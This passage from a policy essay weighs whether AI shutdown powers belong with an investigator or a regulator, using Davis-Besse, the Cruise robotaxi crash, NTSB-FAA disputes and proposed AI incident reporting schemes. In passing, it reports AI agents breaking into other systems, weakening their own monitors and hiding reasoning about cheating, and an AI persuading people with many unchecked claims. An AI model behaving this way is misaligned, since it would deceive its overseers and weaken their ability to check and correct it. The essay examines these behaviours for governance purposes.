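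The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write at the debaters' length and speed, and it then did no better than the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under those limits, it also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of such claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a partner was giving them false claims.

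A regulator should worry about that result in particular, since a developer can supply unlimited claims and a small staff can check only some of them. But when the researchers asked participants again, five to ten months later for most of them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. This fading would help an agency that takes months to decide, but it would help much less in an emergency, when an official may have to decide on the day she hears the argument.

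In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI model raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. AI models can evidently persuade people to act, at least when less than a pound is at stake.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that AI systems could sway the people who audit them, but they did not test whether AI can persuade regulators or investigators. Their participants were members of the public who volunteered for paid surveys, and each conversation presented one side of a question of opinion. Officials deciding on a shutdown would know who was talking, could ask colleagues to check the facts, and would often hear from an opponent. They would also be judging evidence about a machine, and the experiments show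 little about how arguments change beliefs of that kind.

Expertise might partly protect officials from persuasion. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about an issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. This modestly favours a combined body, because its officials would know more about the system than a separate enforcer would. However, the difference is small, and it measures AI's advantage over human persuaders, so it does not show that knowledgeable participants were hard to persuade.

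### A shutdown order that nobody signed

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects American nuclear plants and can order them to close, so it is a combined body in most respects. In 2001 it came within days of shutting Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and then agreed to wait. Its inspector general, Hubert Bell, investigated the decision, and Arora (2013) reproduces his report in *Davis-Besse*.

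That spring, inspectors at another plant had found dangerous cracks in the nozzles, the steel sleeves that carry control rods through the lid of a reactor vessel. If a crack ran all the way around a nozzle, the pressure inside could eject it, and the reactor would lose cooling water. In August the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles, which requires a shutdown, by 31 December or justify a later date. By mid-November, eleven of these twelve plants had inspected, agreed to shut down in time or obtained a short extension. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown on 30 March 2002.

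FirstEnergy argued for months that the plant was safe. It sent photographs from earlier inspections, which NRC staff rejected as too poor to prove anything. It also warned the staff about the cost, the winter electricity supply in that part of Ohio, the shortage of inspection equipment and the extra radiation inspectors would receive. Inspections had found cracks at all six plants of similar design, and the staff were not convinced. On 16 November the director of reactor regulation forwarded a draft shutdown order, which the agency's lawyers had reviewed without objection. The order went to the commissioners five days later.

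Then, around 27 November, the director had a senior manager tell FirstEnergy's president that the order was with the commissioners and ask whether the company could do anything to persuade the NRC not to issue it. That afternoon FirstEnergy offered to shut the reactor down on 16 February, run it slightly cooler until then and keep more of its backup safety equipment available. The new date was almost exactly halfway between the NRC's deadline and the company's, although FirstEnergy said it could not get fuel any earlier.

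On 28 November, 12 to 16 NRC staff met to discuss the offer. Three voted for the order over the offer. The manager running the meeting then asked a narrower question, whether a nozzle ejection or another serious event was likely before 16 February, and everyone agreed that it was not. The director accepted the offer the next day. The agency kept no list of who attended and no record of the analysis.

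The plant shut down on 16 February, as promised. On 7 March its owner found a pineapple-sized cavity in the vessel lid, according to GAO (2004), the audit office of Congress. Leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining three-eighths of an inch thick to hold in the cooling water. GAO called the cavity the industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

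### What persuaded the regulator

Bell concluded that a desire to spare FirstEnergy money had driven the delay "in large part", and that staff seemed to want absolute proof of danger before they would close a plant. Richard Meserve, the chairman, replied for the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003). They accepted one of Bell's five findings in part and rejected the other four. Meserve wrote that the staff had unanimously agreed there was no significant safety concern, and that the cracks turned out to be within the range they had predicted. He thought it unfair to judge the decision by the corrosion, because nobody at the agency had known about it.

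That is a reasonable defence of the prediction about cracks, but one of the three people who had voted for the order disputed the rest of it. Long (2003), in *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision*, told the commissioners that he had agreed only that an ejection was unlikely, and never that there was no significant safety concern. In the first vote, the technical reviewers supported the order, but the managers opposed it and outnumbered them.

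Steven Long, a risk analyst, also explained how the company's view had entered the agency's calculations. FirstEnergy's risk assessment discounted the possibility of ejection for the nozzles nearest the centre of the lid, so the NRC's estimates covered only 65 of the 69 nozzles. They left out the two with acid-eaten cavities beside them and the one with a crack around it. The company could shape the estimates in this way without telling the agency anything false, and the result still looked like the regulator's own.

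Long wrote after the discovery of the cavity, as a dissenter whom events had partly vindicated, and the commissioners were defending their own agency. But they did not dispute the sequence of events. The agency first asked whether FirstEnergy could show that the plant was safe, then whether its own staff could show that the plant was about to fail. Long thought this was circular, because the staff needed the inspection to get the evidence that would justify it. An AI regulator could face the same problem if it had to prove that a model was dangerous before it could stop and examine it.

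The case supports much of the argument against a combined body. The agency had been talking to the company for months, one director could sign the order, and the dissenters lost in a private meeting. The inspector general's inquiry, which followed a complaint from the Union of Concerned Scientists, came too late to affect the decision. If a separate investigator had published the reviewers' view on 28 November, the director would have had to answer it in public.

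He could still have accepted FirstEnergy's offer, though, because nobody else was about to order a stop. The same agency's technical staff had also recognized that the photographs were poor evidence, which a separate enforcer with less expertise might have accepted. Davis-Besse is famous because the delay went badly. The NRC gave another plant, D.C. Cook, 19 extra days that autumn, and few people outside the industry have reason to remember that delay.

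### The robotaxi video

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a company that General Motors (GM) owned. The robotaxi hit her, then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise met regulators soon afterwards and planned to show them a video of the whole event.

In some of those meetings, a poor connection kept the regulators from seeing the video. Cruise's staff never described the dragging aloud and preferred to let the video "speak for itself", according to Fortune's (2024) summary of a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise sent regulators the video in the following weeks. On 24 October, the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) immediately halted Cruise's driverless service. The department, which licenses driverless cars in the state, said one reason was that Cruise had failed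 to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash, a failure Cruise later acknowledged.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish any intention to mislead regulators, as quoted in ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. If so, Cruise's account was incomplete rather than deceptive. However, Cruise had hired the firm, and Smith (2024) noted that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but omitted GM's. Whatever Cruise intended, it kept its robotaxi permits for 22 days after the crash, partly because officials did not have the full story.

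Cruise also had more than one regulator to satisfy. *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023) described the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission as having overlapping jurisdiction over driverless cars. The DMV could suspend its permits without the commission's agreement, so once the DMV had lost confidence in Cruise, the company could not have kept those permits by persuading the commission. This is close to the arrangement in which either body can order a stop.

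The weeks before the suspension show the limits of that arrangement. A second regulator adds little if it attends the same kind of meeting and watches the same broken video feed. It needs its own access to the evidence, such as the power to take the vehicle's recordings directly, or the company can mislead both regulators with one omission.

### What happens if an official does nothing

Under either the AI Kill Switch Act or the FRONTIER Act, a company would need to persuade only one secretary not to act. The FRONTIER Act would also bar other federal officials from restricting a model for catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised controls, but if a developer talked the secretary out of acting, no other federal official could restrict the model on those grounds.

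The two bills differ in what happens when the secretary fails to reach a decision. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company's petition fails if the secretary doesn't respond, so the company gains nothing by overwhelming the department's staff with AI-written analysis. The same rule means a sound objection could go unread. Under the FRONTIER Act, orders expire unless the secretary makes a further finding. If officials were still checking thousands of claims when the time ran out, the order would lapse even though nobody had persuaded them of anything.

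An agency could limit the length of submissions. This might weaken an AI-written case, since the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested lost its advantage when it had to be brief. A limit would also cut material that an honest company needs, so it would work better for arguments than for data. Agencies could more easily require officials to record every approach from a company, including any the agency invited, and to give written reasons on the day they drop an order. In December 2001, the NRC promised FirstEnergy that it would document its reasons for letting Davis-Besse run, and it took a year to do so.

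## Whether companies disclose more to investigators who cannot punish them

In the autumn of 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could at least see that FirstEnergy's photographs of its reactor were poor, but officials can't make allowances for evidence they don't know exists. Defending an old decision, or listening too readily to a company's lawyers, affects only how a regulator judges the evidence it receives. An impartial investigator with half the record may therefore reach worse conclusions than a defensive regulator with all of it.

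One argument for an investigator without shutdown power is that witnesses and companies will disclose damaging facts to her more freely. She can use a subpoena to get answers to the questions she thinks to ask, but a candid engineer will also tell her which questions she has missed. Buie-Moltz (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, quotes Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia's business school, who thinks the worst outcome would be companies hiding vulnerabilities because they expected a report to bring punishment or an unwarranted shutdown.

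### What a company weighs before it reports

Suppose a company discovers that its agents have broken into someone else's system. Let *F* be the cost of reporting this, in fines, lawsuits and lost sales. Let *d* be the chance that outsiders will find out anyway, and *H* the extra penalty for having hidden it. A company that cares only about money will report if *F* is less than *d*(*F* + *H*), which means that

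*H* > *F*(1 − *d*) / *d*.

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $40 million in fines and lawsuits and another $40 million from a month's shutdown, roughly a month's sales for the smallest system the AI Kill Switch Act would cover. If outsiders have a one in four chance of discovering a hidden incident, the penalty for hiding it must exceed $240 million for reporting to cost the company less. Waiving the fines and lawsuits lowers that figure to $120 million. Raising the chance of discovery to one in two instead lowers it to $80 million, and doing both lowers it to $40 million.

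The figures are invented, and companies also care about their reputations and about the people they might hurt. Still, the formula shows that leniency and detection can work together. It also shows that separation has a limit, because a company loses as much when the investigator passes her findings to a regulator who orders a shutdown as when she orders it herself. No government should promise to leave a dangerous system running in return for a report, so *F* will never fall to zero.

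### What the law protects

The provisions that keep the two American boards' conclusions out of damages suits are narrow. Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a damages suit over the accident, but the board interprets "report" to mean only the document that states the probable cause. Passengers suing an airline can still use the investigators' factual reports, and the board publishes much of its evidence. In August 2024 it released interviews with Boeing factory workers while passengers were suing the company.

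The CSB's provision, section 7412(r)(6)(G) of title 42, covers the board's conclusions, findings and recommendations. Like the NTSB's, it applies only to suits for damages, so it does not stop regulators or prosecutors from using a report, and it could not have protected Yenkin-Majestic, the Ohio resin maker, from prosecution. Both provisions help investigators, by keeping them out of other people's lawsuits, more than they help witnesses whose statements may end up in a public file.

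Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, an accident investigation exists only to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Governments must keep witness statements and cockpit recordings for the investigation alone, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of releasing them outweighs the harm to future investigations. But governments can give notice that their own practice differs, and the annex does not prevent a separate criminal case. In 2022, Air France and Airbus went on trial in France over a 2009 crash that French accident investigators had already explained.

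England's health service has the strongest of these protections, known as a "safe space". The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which opened in 2023, can compel hospitals to provide information about failures in patient care, but the law makes it an offence to disclose most of what it collects. The protection does not cover the hospital's own copies of its records, which patients and courts can still obtain. The High Court can order disclosure if the interests of justice outweigh the damage to future investigations. Investigators may also disclose information to address a serious and continuing risk to patients or the public. An AI investigator would especially need this last exception, because officials deciding whether to stop a system need to know about such risks.

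### Why pilots report to NASA

Aviation offers the best natural test of whether people report more to a body that can't punish them. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

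In May 1975 the FAA invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report errors and near misses, and promised them some protection from punishment. Many distrusted the offer because the FAA could suspend their licences. Within months the FAA agreed that the reports should go instead to NASA, which does aviation research but makes no rules for pilots. NASA opened its Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976.

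A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, can send NASA a report. NASA's analysts read it, remove anything that could identify the pilot, and return the strip of the form that carries the pilot's name. The FAA's own regulations bar it from using these reports for enforcement. If it learns of the error another way, it may still record a violation, but it normally waives the penalty if the error was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection excludes accidents and crimes. The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now receives roughly 100,000 a year.

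This is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes under the right conditions, but it is weaker evidence for separation. The FAA's scheme lasted less than a year, which is too short for a good comparison with NASA's. The growth in reports since then is partly due to more air traffic and easier ways of filing. NASA also offered a recipient without enforcement power, anonymity, and the FAA's promise of leniency all at once, so its totals can't show which of these persuaded the pilots. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats the choice of who receives reports and the anonymity of reporters as separate parts of a system's design.

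A later FAA scheme suggests that the promise not to punish mattered a good deal. Since the late 1990s many airlines have run safety action programmes, in which a committee from the airline, the employees' union and the FAA reviews staff reports. People still report even though the regulator sees what they say, because the FAA has agreed in advance not to punish the errors the committee accepts.

England may provide a test in the opposite direction, because a 2025 review for the government recommended moving the health investigators into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can restrict their services. If that happens, comparing what staff disclose before and after would be more informative than anything in the aviation record.

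Reports to NASA also come from individuals, who have a licence and a career to protect. A company reporting an AI incident has to consider its investors, customers and competitors as well, and leniency from one regulator will affect only some of those concerns. A scheme that took reports only from companies would miss the closest AI equivalent of a pilot, an engineer who notices something wrong and fears her employer more than the government.

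### Copying the scheme for AI

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies and other organisations, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's system as a precedent and says SAFE would promote shared learning, not blame or enforcement. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped draft the proposal. The announcement does not name OpenAI or Anthropic, whose agents had caused the most prominent incidents.

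Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out the draft terms. Members would report cases in which an AI system broke into someone else's system or exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also report certain near misses. The steps would be as follows:

1. Tell affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive gives a limit of 72 hours for customers.
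2. Send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
3. Publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where appropriate.
4. Report on repairs within 90 days.

A member could not escape this duty by saying it thought the agent was working in a simulation. That would be an obvious excuse, since several of the summer's incidents began with tests that developers believed were isolated.

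SAFE cannot punish its members, but it cannot stop others from doing so, because it has no formal safe harbour to limit how plaintiffs and prosecutors use a report. It collects reports as NASA does in aviation, but without a promise like the FAA's to limit their use in enforcement. An Nvidia vice-president told Axios that there had been very little pushback, but agreeing to a draft in August is much less risky for a company than sending in a damaging report.

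The comparison with aviation is also a little confused. Another Nvidia executive told Axios that SAFE followed NASA's system, and likened the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder. But the NTSB uses flight recorders as evidence, while NASA's system relies on voluntary reports. SAFE's draft sensibly calls for both kinds of evidence, but people need a reason to speak, whereas a recorder only has to be running and protected from tampering.

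GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, puts more weight on the law. It recommends compulsory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use, independent investigation of the serious ones, and legal requirements specifying which data developers must preserve. It also recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports. A pilot makes sense because it isn't clear how generous a safe harbour has to be before companies change their behaviour. If it covered only events that affected nobody outside the company, as the FAA's excludes accidents, it might miss about half of the recent cases. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies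 disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party.

A safe harbour also needs the agreement of everyone who might punish the company. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the White House's Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On 12 November the task force discussed leniency, but accounts differ on who would receive it. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack had overwhelmed.

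Relief for victims would give an AI developer no direct reason to confess. It could still help, because victims who report attacks make outsiders more likely to trace those attacks to the developer, which raises *d* in the formula. Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

The Federal Trade Commission's chairman sits on the task force, so at least one enforcer heard the argument for leniency. But the task force can't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, and its public position moved from threats to incentives in about a month. A pilot can look up the FAA's rule before deciding whether to report, while an AI company would have to guess what the policy will be when its case comes up.

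### What the threat of punishment can obtain

The companies' record since July gives little reason to rely on their goodwill. According to TechRadar's article, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm one involving its Gemini model. The article's author has a firm that sells security services, but CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* also says that companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

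Fear of punishment may explain some of these delays, but so may the lack of any penalty for silence. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* found no general duty in the United States to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Some companies face stricter rules. A public company, for example, must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material. According to GovAI, OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities about the Hugging Face break-in. A single notification is weak evidence, especially as the break-in soon became public, but it shows that at least one company has reported to a regulator that can fine it.

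*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal, suggests milder pressure for a voluntary scheme. Developers would pay a deposit when they joined and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. The paper also recommends a safe harbour if governments write reporting into law. In the formula, the deposit raises *H* and the safe harbour lowers *F*.

Shutdown power also helps a regulator get records once it knows about an incident. Before an order, a company loses nothing by delaying and may gain time. After an order, it loses sales every day, so a regulator that refuses to lift the order until it has the records will probably get them quickly. An investigator who can only ask a court to enforce a subpoena has no comparable leverage. The suspension of Cruise's robotaxi permits will also have taught other companies that leaving out damaging facts can hurt them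 more than disclosing them.

None of this helps with incidents the regulator doesn't know about. Fear of a shutdown is most likely to keep a company quiet before it first reports an incident, and most likely to make it cooperate afterwards. Lawmakers could therefore waive fines for companies that report an incident promptly and penalise those that then withhold evidence, whichever body holds the shutdown power.

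### Evidence that needs no goodwill

AI agents leave far more records than pilots do. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, say that an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. If an agent sent a customer's private data to a stranger after reading a web page with hidden instructions, the logs could show which page it read and what it did next. The documentation could show whether the developer had built a filter for such instructions, and the tool records could show whether the agent had more access than its task required.

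If the law made companies keep all this, an investigator would depend much less on their candour. For now, the voluntary practices that federal agencies issued in October ask developers to preserve a model's weights and its training and testing environments as far as an investigation needs them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. An investigator also needs the logs made at the time, which matter more than a later re-run because AI systems may respond differently under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a federal workshop saw this variation as an obstacle to reproducing incidents.

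Agents can also interfere with the record. TechRadar's article notes that some have weakened their own monitors, and it recommends relying on logs made by the system that received the agent's actions. An investigator could get those logs from the victim or a cloud provider without asking the developer.

A model's written reasoning is harder to protect. Ezell and colleagues cite research finding that penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide the behaviour. If prosecutors and plaintiffs came to rely on this reasoning, a company would have a motive to train its next model not to write incriminating passages, which would deprive investigators of some of their best evidence. The threat of punishment could therefore still reduce the evidence available under compulsory logging, although a regulator could forbid that kind of training.

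Staff may also suspect a cause that no log records. After a 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the company thought that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined badly. Even with every log, an outsider would have struggled to know which changes to test first.

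## What is lost when the investigator cannot act

An investigator who cannot order a shutdown must persuade someone else to act, even if the investigator has complete logs and a frank engineer to explain them. That person may refuse, take too long, or act without understanding the failure. All three have happened in American transport, but the regulators often had information and reasons of their own, so separating investigation from the power to act did not always cause the harm.

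### The cargo door

On 12 June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10, a jet built by McDonnell Douglas, blew open over Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the hold, and the higher pressure in the cabin broke part of the floor, which carried the control cables to the tail. The crew landed in Detroit with damaged controls, and nobody died. Investigators learned that a ground worker could force the outside handle shut while the latches were only partly closed, so the door looked secure when it wasn't. In early July the NTSB recommended that the FAA require a lock whose handle would not close unless the latches had engaged, and floor vents that would relieve the pressure if a door failed.

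The FAA could have made the changes compulsory with an airworthiness directive, and staff in its Los Angeles office had drafted one. Instead, the agency's head, John Shaffer, agreed with the president of the company's Douglas division that Douglas would send the airlines service bulletins, which were optional. On 3 March 1974 the rear cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 blew open minutes after the plane left Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control, and all 346 people on board died. The FAA then ordered a better lock, and in 1975 it ordered changes to protect the floors of large jets.

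If the NTSB could have issued orders in July 1972, the Turkish plane would probably have had a different lock. But letting the FAA do both jobs might have changed nothing. The FAA's own engineers also wanted an order, but the one official who could overrule them had settled the matter with the manufacturer, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's director later did with the owner of Davis-Besse. An order could also have failed in practice. The manufacturer had recorded that its workers fitted an interim repair to the Turkish plane before delivery, but they had not.

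The Transportation Department has had to answer the NTSB in writing, with reasons, since the act that President Ford signed ten months after the Paris crash. If that duty had existed in 1972, the department would have had to explain in a public letter why voluntary bulletins were enough. That might have embarrassed the FAA into ordering the changes, though later experience suggests that a regulator can tolerate such embarrassment for a long time.

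### Collision warnings

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter on a training flight collided with an American Airlines regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, killing 67 people. The FAA already required aircraft in crowded airspace to broadcast their positions using equipment called ADS-B Out, but it did not require ADS-B In, which receives those broadcasts and warns pilots of nearby traffic. The NTSB had been recommending since 2008 that ADS-B In be made compulsory, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*.

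The NTSB (2026) simulated what the jet's crew would have heard with ADS-B In. They would have heard a first spoken warning 59 seconds before the collision and a second 35 seconds before. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position that night, but ground stations can relay the radar position of such an aircraft to ADS-B In receivers.

The board adopted its final report in January 2026 with 50 recommendations, 35 of them for the FAA. According to KEYT, it listed the FAA's "failure to act on recommendations" about midair collisions as part of the probable cause. The board had every reason to rate its own earlier advice highly, and it also ran the simulation. Even so, a minute's warning is a long time for two crews relying on their eyes at night.

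Opponents objected to the requirement mainly because of its cost. House transportation committee chair Sam Graves thought it would burden private pilots. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy replied that portable receivers cost as little as $400, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. Equipping an airliner costs about $50,000, and American Airlines had already equipped 298 of its Airbus A321s. The main airline pilots' union wants warnings built into the cockpit rather than left to portable devices, so $400 may understate the cost of doing it properly.

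The two agencies disagree partly because they have different jobs. The FAA has to weigh costs when it writes a rule, while the NTSB can recommend whatever it thinks would prevent the next accident, without weighing the harm of acting needlessly. A regulator will therefore sometimes be right to ignore an investigator's advice. The FAA was wrong to ignore the advice on the DC-10 lock, and at these prices it was probably wrong to ignore the advice on ADS-B In for airliners too.

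### Two bills and a one-vote defeat

The FAA had not required ADS-B In, so the dispute moved to Congress. In December 2025, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would have required ADS-B In for commercial and military flights in busy airspace. The Pentagon then withdrew its support because of the burden on military aircraft, and the bill failed in the House by one vote.

House committee leaders wrote their own bill, the ALERT Act, which at first did not require ADS-B In. On 26 February 2026 the NTSB told them it could not support the bill. The board published a side-by-side comparison of the bill with its recommendations and met with the committee leaders over several weeks. By late March the bill had a revised text that would address the board's recommendations once the agencies had carried it out, according to the NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board*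 (2026). The House passed its bill, but Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the senators leading work on the ROTOR Act, thought it too weak.

AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* reported that on 17 November the leaders of the two transportation committees agreed in principle to require ADS-B In on any aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out. They left the rules for military aircraft to further talks with the armed services committees, and those rules were still unsettled in early December, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. Senator Jerry Moran, who chairs the Senate's aviation subcommittee, said he would not be surprised if the legislation slipped into 2027 (Daleo 2026, *Congress' ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says*). Both bills lapse if Congress does not act by 3 January.

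The NTSB was able to change a bill within a month without any power to order anything, but only after 67 people had died, and almost two years after those deaths there was still no law. In July, Homendy complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026) that the country was "no closer" to closing many of the gaps. According to an AI-generated summary attached to Daleo's article, 47 of the 50 recommendations were still open in November. That count understates progress, because the board keeps a recommendation open until the recipient finishes the work, which usually takes several years. For instance, the FAA has already barred controllers from relying only on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft.

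### What the 82 per cent counts

The NTSB usually answers the charge that regulators ignore it by citing the share of its closed recommendations that recipients have carried out. Its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* gives that share as 82 per cent of more than 13,000. The trade publication AIN gave the same percentage in *NTSB* (2007), so the rate has barely moved in nearly twenty years.

The figure depends on what the board has closed. When it issues a recommendation, staff mark it open. Board members later classify the recipient's response as acceptable or unacceptable, and they can leave the recommendation open in either case. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* sets out the main ways to close one:

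- The recipient did what the board asked, did more, or met the same goal by another route. These outcomes count as acceptable.
- The recipient refused and the board saw no point in arguing further, or the recipient never replied. These count as unacceptable.
- The recipient convinced the board that the advice was wrong, events made it irrelevant, or the board replaced it with a newer recommendation.

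A recommendation that an agency resists for fifteen years does not lower the rate while it stays open. If the rate were calculated over all of the more than 15,700 recommendations the board has issued, it would be around 70 per cent so far. That figure is rough, because the board counts a recommendation once when it issues it but may count it once per recipient when it closes it. Unfinished work also counts as failure in this calculation. The 18 per cent that recipients did not carry out includes advice the board itself withdrew, so not all of it is refusal.

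The totals for recent years look quite different for the federal regulators that an AI investigator would most resemble in its dealings.

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable, 2025 | Closed as unacceptable, 2025 | Open with an unacceptable response, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
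| All transport agencies and the Coast Guard | 36 | 7 | 197 |

Across all recipients, including companies and states, the NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable in 2025 and 12 as unacceptable. Its web page, *Safety Recommendations*, gives 67 and 9 for the same year and does not explain the difference. Either way, about nine in ten closures were acceptable, but the FAA refused six of the fifteen recommendations to it that the board closed.

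Journalists' independent counts were also less favourable. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* found that the board had closed nearly a quarter of its recommendations to the FAA since 2000 as unacceptable or replaced them after a later crash. Trains' *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) cites a journalism centre's count that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only five of 81 recommendations.

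These figures give every recommendation equal weight, so rewriting a maintenance manual counts as much as fitting collision warnings to every airliner, and recipients accept inexpensive changes more readily. The figures also can't show how many recipients would have made the change anyway.

The refusals are at least public, so anyone can read both sides and decide who was right. In 2019 the board asked the FAA to define "aerial work" narrowly, so that operators could not use an exception meant for working flights to avoid stricter requirements. The FAA replied that leaving the term undefined let it judge a wider range of activities. The board disagreed but gave up in 2025, closing the recommendation and recording the FAA's response as unacceptable. After six years, passengers still had only the protection the FAA had chosen to give them.

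### Regulators that stop first

In recent aviation accidents, the FAA acted without waiting for a final report. Separation may therefore cause less delay than people fear, though delay is the drawback they tend to expect most because final reports take so long.

| Accident | Days to the FAA's first stop | Months to the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 737 MAX 8, Indonesia, 29 October 2018 | 135 | 12 |
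| Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX 8, 10 March 2019 | 3 | 45 |
| Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 door plug, 5 January 2024 | 1 | 17 |
| Collision near Reagan National, 29 January 2025 | 2 | 12 |

In the two MAX 8 crashes, flight-control software relied on a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, after China and the European Union had already done so. It cited satellite tracking data and evidence from the Ethiopian crash site that suggested the two flights had gone wrong in a similar way. Nobody had yet established the cause of the second crash, but two similar crashes of new aircraft of the same type within five months made danger likely enough to justify the grounding.

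The FAA's decision to let the planes fly for 135 days after the Lion Air crash is harder to defend. The agency sent pilots emergency instructions in November 2018, and later that month Indonesian investigators published a preliminary report describing the sensor and the repeated nose-down commands. In December the FAA's own analysts estimated that, without a repair, the fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The planes kept flying while Boeing worked on new software, and 157 people died on the Ethiopian flight. Separation didn't cause this missed danger, because the FAA had both the investigators' early findings and its own risk estimate.

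Regulators also lift stop orders before the final report. The MAX 8 returned to American service after 20 months, two years before Ethiopia published its findings. The FAA cleared the MAX 9 to fly two weeks before the NTSB reported that the door plug's bolts had been missing, because inspectors could check each plane for bolts without knowing who had left them out. An interim order can be short when someone can test directly for the dangerous condition.

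Interim orders can also cause needless shutdowns. When the FAA suspends or revokes a licence or an airline's certificate in an emergency, the NTSB's appeals process can catch a mistake quickly, although the order normally stays in force during the appeal. A judge must hold a hearing within 30 days, and if the case goes to the full board, the board must rule within 60 days of the first appeal. The holder can argue that there is no emergency, and if the board agrees, the order does not take effect until the appeal is over. The board received 68 emergency cases in 2025. Nine people or firms disputed the emergency, and one won.

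Federal law gives the holder 48 hours to raise that objection and the board five days to decide it. The AI Kill Switch Act sets the same time limits, but its petition goes to the secretary who issued the order.

### Investigators who see the danger first

Separation causes delay when the investigator finds a danger that the regulator has not acted on. The NTSB can respond by issuing an urgent recommendation, and two cases from 2025 show how much the results can vary.

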